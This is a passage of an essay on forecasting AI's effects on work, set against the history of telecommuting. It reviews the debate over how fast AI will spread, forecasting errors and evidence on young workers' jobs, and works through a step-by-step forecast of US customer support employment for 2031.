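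A new insurer using AI could start without a claims department, and its older rivals would have to respond. Telecommuting did not put similar pressure on established firms, because a firm with no offices was only somewhat cheaper to run. Yotzov and colleagues find higher AI use among younger firms, but that does not show that younger firms are displacing older ones.

### Decades or years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. *Lab vs. Life* sets out the stages they describe. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits then change to make good use of them. Narayanan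 and Kapoor expect the last stage to take decades, however fast the first is.

The history of remote work supports them on that last stage. Firms had the products by about 2010 and did not reorganise until they were forced to. The early data on AI also fit, since many people have adopted it but few organisations have changed. The tracker found that AI reached its present share of workers in a third of the time personal computers took, but this doesn't contradict them, because it measures the third stage.

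*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that adoption is slow where safety matters and institutions have to adapt, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. The more serious challenge is that the fastest scenario doesn't depend on ordinary firms adopting AI. In *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems automate the research that improves AI and within a few years far surpass people. The early part of this requires one company to reorganise its own research department, which it has the skills and motive to do without persuading anyone else. A century of slow adoption by insurers and law firms is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly it could happen.

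Once AI systems can do whole jobs, their adoption is easier to compare with the spread of remote work. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the claim that AI will transform the world from the claim that it will do so very soon after superintelligence arrives. Firms might need little reorganisation to use a system that could do a whole job, because a manager could give it work as they would a new colleague. Firms that learned after 2020 to manage people through messages and shared files may find this easier. But such a system would still face regulators, customers and courts.

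The two sides are closer on this than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds unless there is a break such as self-improving AI, a possibility he thinks people should take seriously. He denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative while still expecting human and organisational change to set the pace. They are founding a research group to study both self-improvement and the bottlenecks. The main open question is whether self-improvement will happen soon, and nobody can determine that from the history of telecommuting.

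### Forecasts that were too low

If forecasters had been overestimating AI as they overestimated telecommuting, sceptics could simply mark every forecast down. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the opposite. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including some of his own:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
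|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
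| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on jobs and GDP by now (most forecasters) | None | None |

Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public made the least accurate forecasts of AI progress. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious. In December 2024 more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, but in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, was close. Progress has run at 70–90% of the pace it described. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning roughly $65 billion.

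The errors get smaller further down the table. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was about a third of the true figure, the forecast for AI's share of work tasks was about 30% too low, and the forecast of no large effect on jobs or GDP was right. Telecommuting forecasts showed the opposite pattern. Forecasters were roughly right about what people could do from home, much too high on how many would, and most wrong about the effect on cities.

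So a rule such as "forecasts of new technology are too high" does not carry over to AI. Nor does the rule that they are too low, because Todd's forecasts looked one or two years ahead and the 1993 telecommuting forecast looked ten. A forecaster who underestimates AI's capability this year could still overestimate job losses in 2035. Yotzov and colleagues also warn against relying mainly on historical analogy, since AI may have no close precedent.

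### Jobs so far

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the November 2025 version, employment in this group had fallen 16% relative to less exposed work. In the August 2026 revision, the gap was 19%. The revision found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

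The 19% gap measures employment relative to less exposed work, so it isn't the share of jobs lost. If employment in less exposed work had grown by 10%, the same gap would mean that employment in more exposed work had fallen by about 11%. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it is largest in occupations where AI does the task instead of helping someone do it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The distinction between AI replacing workers and helping them is even less certain, because Bick and colleagues list the Brynjolfsson team's work among studies that rely on chat logs to measure AI use by occupation.

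Remote work also makes AI's effect on hiring harder to isolate. Barrero and colleagues find in the SWAA that hybrid workers use AI the most and people who are always on site use it the least, so jobs exposed to one are often exposed to the other. Firms may be hiring fewer beginners because they are hard to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains after controlling for remote work. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found some evidence that unemployment among graduates in summer 2026 was related to whether an occupation could be done remotely.

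Their main result was that graduate unemployment did not jump. They compared 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years, and with older graduates and young people without degrees. None of the comparisons showed a significant rise, even after they added graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the payroll evidence, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant lowers employment in an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed.

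French data show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer people are also leaving or losing jobs, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily is about the same as at others.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, and to raise productivity by 1.4%. About nine in ten had seen no effect on either so far. American employees answering the same question expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%. The executives' 0.7% forecast deserves some weight because, after 2020, executives' forecasts for their own firms were off by a few points, while their forecasts about office staff in general changed sharply.

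Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said that he expected more displacement by now than there has been, according to Fairlie and Wu. The 19% gap is in the direction Amodei expected, but it is far smaller than his forecast and covers only the most exposed occupations. It widened by about three points between the November 2025 and August 2026 versions of the study. At that pace it would still be well short of half in 2030, when his five years end, though the AI systems behind it are improving much faster than the technology for working from home ever did.

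## How to forecast a second-order effect of AI

Customer support is a useful case for applying the telecommuting record to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that customer support would be "totally gone", yet outsourcing in the Philippines was still growing in August, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). Job losses in customer support would be a second-order effect, because they depend on what employers do with the technology. A forecast for 2031, about five years ahead, has five steps: writing down the claim, estimating a chain of fractions, choosing an adoption lag, looking for events that could break the trend, and setting dates for revising the answer.

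### Writing a claim that someone can score

Forecasts about customer service jobs often count different things. Forrester predicts that AI will have eliminated 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030. Renascence's *Forrester* (2026) reports that the same firm expects about 350,000 fewer American agents by 2031, a drop of about 13%. The larger figure may leave out the new jobs that Forrester also expects, or cover a different group of workers.

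Other figures count employers instead of jobs. The business research firm Gartner (2025) found that 20% of the 321 customer service leaders it surveyed had cut staff because of AI. A leader who cut two agents out of 500 counts the same as one who cut all 500.

A better claim is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual occupational survey will show X% fewer customer service representatives in the United States in May 2031 than in May 2025. It specifies a measure, a date and an official definition of the job. It also covers losses from every cause, because the survey can't show why a job disappeared.

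The latest count, for May 2025, was about 2.6 million. The Daily Herald reports that this was 130,180 (4.8%) fewer than a year earlier. If that pace continued for six years, the total fall would be 26%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own projections are much lower. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), which includes the self-employed, projects a fall of 5.5%, from 2,814,000 in 2024 to 2,660,300 in 2034. The next edition, *Occupations with the largest job declines*, puts the 2025 figure at 2,666,000, so nearly all of the fall projected for ten years had happened in one. The Bureau then projected a further fall of 5.3% by 2035.

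The figure hardly moves because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster, so its projection is best read as a forecast for a world in which AI changes little. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) found that the Bureau often gets the direction of change right but has understated the overall size of shifts between occupations by a factor of two to three. Doubling or tripling the projected fall of 5.3% gives 11–16% over ten years.

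### From what AI could do to the jobs that go

A forecast that stopped at what AI could do would be a maximum-potential forecast, like the early ones that Tal reviewed. Mokhtarian's remedy in the 1990s was to multiply a series of fractions, and the same method works here. The ranges below are estimates for May 2031:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support work that AI could do well enough | 50% | 70% | 90% |
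| Share of that work that employers are allowed, and willing, to hand over | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Share of employers that hand it over and cut jobs, weighted by size | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of the permitted work that those employers take off the payroll | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Share of the cuts that remain after rehiring and extra demand | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Fall in jobs because of AI | 2% | 11% | 39% |

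The Bureau ranks customer service representatives among the 206 occupations most exposed to AI, but TechInformed notes that this ranking only compares occupations with one another. It doesn't give the share of their work that AI could do. Business figures are more useful for estimating that share. According to Customer Experience Dive, the software company Salesforce cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, or 44%, and credited AI agents. Salesforce also sells AI agents, so it had a reason to make the cut look easy. Still, if one company could do this by 2025, half of all support work seems a cautious lower limit for what AI could do by 2031.

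The second fraction is mostly guesswork. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* says many contact centres will miss projected rates of automation, some because mistakes could have serious consequences where regulation, safety or money is involved, and others because their AI isn't connected to the systems that hold customers' records. Forrester doesn't quantify either obstacle, so the range of 50–80% is wide.

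Survey data are available for the third and fourth fractions. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a newer Gartner survey of 275 leaders, 21% of whom had cut agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If AI could have taken over only a quarter of the work, as in the low column, those employers cut two-thirds of the jobs they could have. Using the high column's figures, they cut less than a quarter of the jobs they could have. The range for 2031 is 50–80% because employers will have had six years instead of 18 months.

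The last fraction allows for offsetting behaviour. About 7% of the leaders had rehired people after earlier cuts, as many as a third of those who had cut staff. Extra demand matters too, since 55% of leaders in the 2025 survey had kept staffing stable while serving more customers.

As a rough check, 21% of employers cutting 16.7% of their agents comes to 3.5% of jobs in 18 months, if those employers are of average size. Rehiring would lower this somewhat. The low column therefore describes a future with almost no further AI cuts.

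The range of 2–39% is too wide to be much use, though its ends are less likely than its middle if the fractions are unrelated. If each had a one in ten chance of reaching its high value, the chance of all five doing so would be one in 100,000. But a much better AI system would raise several of them together, just as Mokhtarian's fractions rose together in 2020. The high column therefore plausibly describes what might follow such an event, and it needs its own probability.

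### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

The third row, the share of employers that act by 2031, depends on the adoption lag. One way to estimate it is to ask how far older technologies had spread at a similar age. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so May 2031 is about eight and a half years later. The table applies each technology's spread after eight years to the middle column, leaving the other four fractions unchanged:

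| Comparison | Spread after about eight years | Fall in support jobs because of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, counted from the first power stations in 1882 | Almost none of factory power | About 0% |
| Electric motors, counted from 1899 | About 20% of factory power | 4% |
| Office computers, counted from the IBM PC in 1981 | 37% of workers | 8% |
| Home broadband, counted from 2000 | 55% of adults | 12% |

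When a forecast relies on a past technology, the starting date matters as much as the choice of technology. Factories had little use for power from central stations in 1882. Electric motors supplied only about 5% of factory power in 1899 and about half by 1919. The large gains in output came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt factories so that each machine had its own motor instead of drawing power from a central shaft. People who compare AI with electricity and expect decades of delay are usually thinking of that rebuilding.

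Office computers and broadband are the better guides to AI so far. About a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job three years after the PC appeared, and about a quarter of adults had broadband at home by 2004. In customer support, a fifth of employers had cut staff within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is a later stage than buying the technology. This rules out the slowest comparison. But broadband is also a warning, because the remote work it made possible did not become common until 2020.

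None of these three technologies replaced a whole occupation at once. A forecaster on the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, suggests photo processing as a comparison that comes closer. The number of people doing this work fell by half between 2010 and 2015, or about 13% a year, several years after digital cameras had overtaken film.

Customer support could shrink that fast without layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projected an average of 373,400 openings a year for 2022–32, all to replace people leaving the occupation. These openings equal about 13% of the occupation's jobs, so it would shrink by about that much a year if every employer stopped replacing leavers. In the newer Gartner survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, but only 20% were making forced reductions.

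### One event, two branches

A forecaster can account for a sudden event by estimating what would happen with and without it. Suppose someone in 2010 expected Americans to keep working 7% of their days at home unless a shock raised the share to 25%. There had been four pandemics since 1918, which implies a chance of about 4% a year. If half of them were severe enough to close offices for months, the chance of a shock was about 2% a year.

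The chance of ten years without a shock is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of the jump. The mean forecast is (0.82 × 7%) + (0.18 × 25%), or about 10%. That is three points too high if there is no shock and 15 points too low if there is one.

Since the share stays at 7% in 82% of cases, the median is 7%, the same as if the forecaster had never thought of a pandemic. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile would run from 7% to 25%, showing that a large rise was possible but not what would cause it.

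Reporting both branches, the trigger and its probability is more useful than reporting only the mean. A company that signed a ten-year lease in 2010 on the basis of the mean would have taken slightly less space than usual. With the branches, it might have taken the usual space and paid extra for the right to leave early. The conclusion also depends less on the guess of 2% a year. At 1% a year the chance of a jump within ten years is 10%, and at 4% it is 34%, but the levels in the two branches are still 7% and 25%.

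Customer support, like other uses of AI, still has a coordination barrier, though a weaker one than remote work had. The first company to automate risks losing customers who dislike talking to a machine, because they can move to a rival that still has people answering the phone. That risk disappears once most of its rivals have automated too.

Several events could speed up the change or stop it:

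- **A rival's success.** If a large company cut its support costs by half and kept its customers, competitors would have evidence that it works and less fear of losing business.
- **A new model.** A system that reliably handled whole cases would raise most of the fractions at once.
- **A recession.** American employers have tended to cut routine jobs during recessions. Fewer people resign in a recession, though, so hiring freezes would work more slowly.
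- **A law.** Clear rules on who pays for an AI system's mistakes could remove a reason to wait. A right to speak to a person would protect jobs.
- **A cyberattack.** If criminals tricked support systems into handing over customers' accounts, many companies would probably put people back on the phones.

The middle column of the fractions can represent the gradual branch, and the high column can represent what happens after a trigger. Other causes, such as older kinds of automation, would also remove some jobs. The official projection of job losses, about half a percent a year or 3% over six years, is a rough allowance for them, though it includes a small effect from AI.

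| Branch | Fall in jobs, May 2025 to May 2031 | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | 14% | 2.2 million |
| A trigger in 2027, with rivals following quickly | 41% | 1.5 million |

A reasonable guess is that the second branch has a one in four chance, which gives a mean fall of about 20%. The branches are less distinct here than in the remote work example, because employers can cut at different times. If a trigger came at the end of 2029 and jobs then disappeared as fast as they did in photo processing, AI would have removed only about 18% of them by May 2031. A fall of 20–25% is therefore possible, but it would probably mean that a larger fall was under way.

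### What expert panels add

The most relevant research on conditional forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Each person gave an overall forecast, a forecast for each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030), and a probability for each scenario.

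The median economist's overall forecast was for growth of an ordinary 2.5% a year in both periods. In the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, the median forecast was 3.5% a year by 2050, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55%. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The overall figure alone does not show that they expected a very different economy if it happened.

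The survey also found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of capability would therefore leave much of the argument about jobs unsettled.

The 14% is a starting point for the customer support trigger, but it is probably too low. The rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory as well as AI systems that surpass all customer service agents, and a company does not need the robots to replace its call centre. However, the scenarios describe what AI can do, and the deep branch also requires employers to act on it quickly. One in four is a judgement that allows for both points.

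Expert panels can also show how quickly forecasts go out of date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) set out a plan to survey computer scientists, economists and others every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, held between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3 hours 24 minutes. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

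The same round repeated a question from nine months earlier, which asked participants to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 from 1 to 10. The average answer had risen by 0.2 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Only 15% of participants had raised their answer by more than a point, and 11% had lowered it by that much. Opinions about long-run effects were changing much more slowly than the technology. That may be sensible, since the telecommuting record shows how weak the link between a technology's progress and its long-run effects can be, but it may also be anchoring, in which people stay too close to their first answer.

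There is little direct evidence that anyone can forecast social change ten or more years ahead. Superforecasters mostly earned the title in a tournament about world politics, where most questions closed within about a year. Metaculus warns that its questions about jobs run longer than its usual ones and that past accuracy doesn't guarantee future accuracy. Its median forecast is that total US employment will be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Metaculus also asks forecasters what would happen if AI stopped improving, which should make it possible to separate AI's effect from other causes.

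### Early indicators and dates for revision

The first time to revise the forecast will be spring 2027, when the Bureau should publish its count for May 2026. The gradual branch implies a fall of about 2.5% a year, and the deep branch an average of more than 8%. Another fall of 5% would be a good reason to raise the chance of the deep branch, and a fall of 1% or 2% to lower it.

The official survey is slow to show changes, however, because each year's estimate combines about three years of responses. A sudden collapse in 2030 would show up only partly in the figure for May 2031. The Bureau advises caution in using the survey to measure trends, so forecasters also need faster indicators.

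Job advertisements should move first, because employers stop hiring before they lay people off. Forrester puts customer service postings at about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs are above theirs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* gives a quarterly headcount, which in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall was the steepest.

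That series needs a second source. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call-centre employment is still rising fast, whereas Revelio finds that it has stalled or declined in middle-income countries. The disagreement affects how to read the American count, because a company that moves its call centre to Manila removes jobs from that count even if AI replaces nobody. If American employment falls while overseas employment rises, the cause is probably offshoring, but if both fall, AI is more likely.

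Employers' plans predicted remote work better than anything else after 2020, so Gartner's surveys are worth following too. Gartner (2026) found that 31% of service leaders had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to by the end of March 2027. About 21% had already cut jobs, and if that share is about the same next summer, employers are not carrying out their plans. Gartner also predicted in February that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. At most a third had rehired by the latest survey, but another 11% of all leaders said they planned to. If most of them do, the share of cuts that remain should be nearer 60% than 90%.

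Forecasters should revise the forecast as soon as a trigger occurs, rather than wait for the next scheduled date. They should also lower the probability of the second branch as time passes without a trigger. If none had occurred by the end of 2029, too little time would remain for a 41% fall by May 2031, however likely a fall of that size still was by 2035.

### How the procedure can fail

The fractions are less precise than they look. Two of the five in the customer support chain are largely guesses, and a single uncertain fraction can determine the result, as the adoption rate did in the U.S. Department of Transportation's 1993 forecast. Raising the share of employers that act from 50% to 75% increases the gradual fall due to AI from 11% to 17%.

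The list of possible triggers may also omit the event that matters, as the telecommuting forecasts omitted a pandemic. A forecaster can leave some probability for an unlisted trigger, but nobody knows how much to leave, and early indicators are less useful when no one knows what to watch for.

Definitions can change during the forecast period. In the newer Gartner survey, 71% of leaders were moving agents into different roles within service and support. If those people become "AI supervisors" and the Bureau classifies them elsewhere, the count of agents will fall although they still have jobs. Expert panels' answers can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected an error in how it had presented one result, according to discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked what share of the panel would eventually say that a scenario had come true, but first reported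 the answers as the chance of the scenario. An answer of 25% could mean a one in four chance that the whole panel will say so, or near certainty that a quarter of it will.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring among the other weaknesses of expert surveys. Selection bias could be serious in the Karger survey, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The researchers adjusted the economists' answers for experience and continent but could not adjust for their interest in AI.

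Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about cause. Suppose experts expect support jobs to fall by 40% if a major company successfully automates its call centre. Some of those jobs would disappear because rivals copied the company. The rest would disappear anyway, but the forecast includes them because the automation is most likely to succeed if AI is already very good. Preventing that one company from automating would therefore save far fewer jobs than the forecast seems to imply.

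Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, told Gibson that some companies cut staff because of what they expect AI to deliver, and then have to rehire. If many people believed a forecast that half of support jobs will disappear, companies could make cuts that look like early confirmation, and the error would become clear only when they rehired a year or two later.
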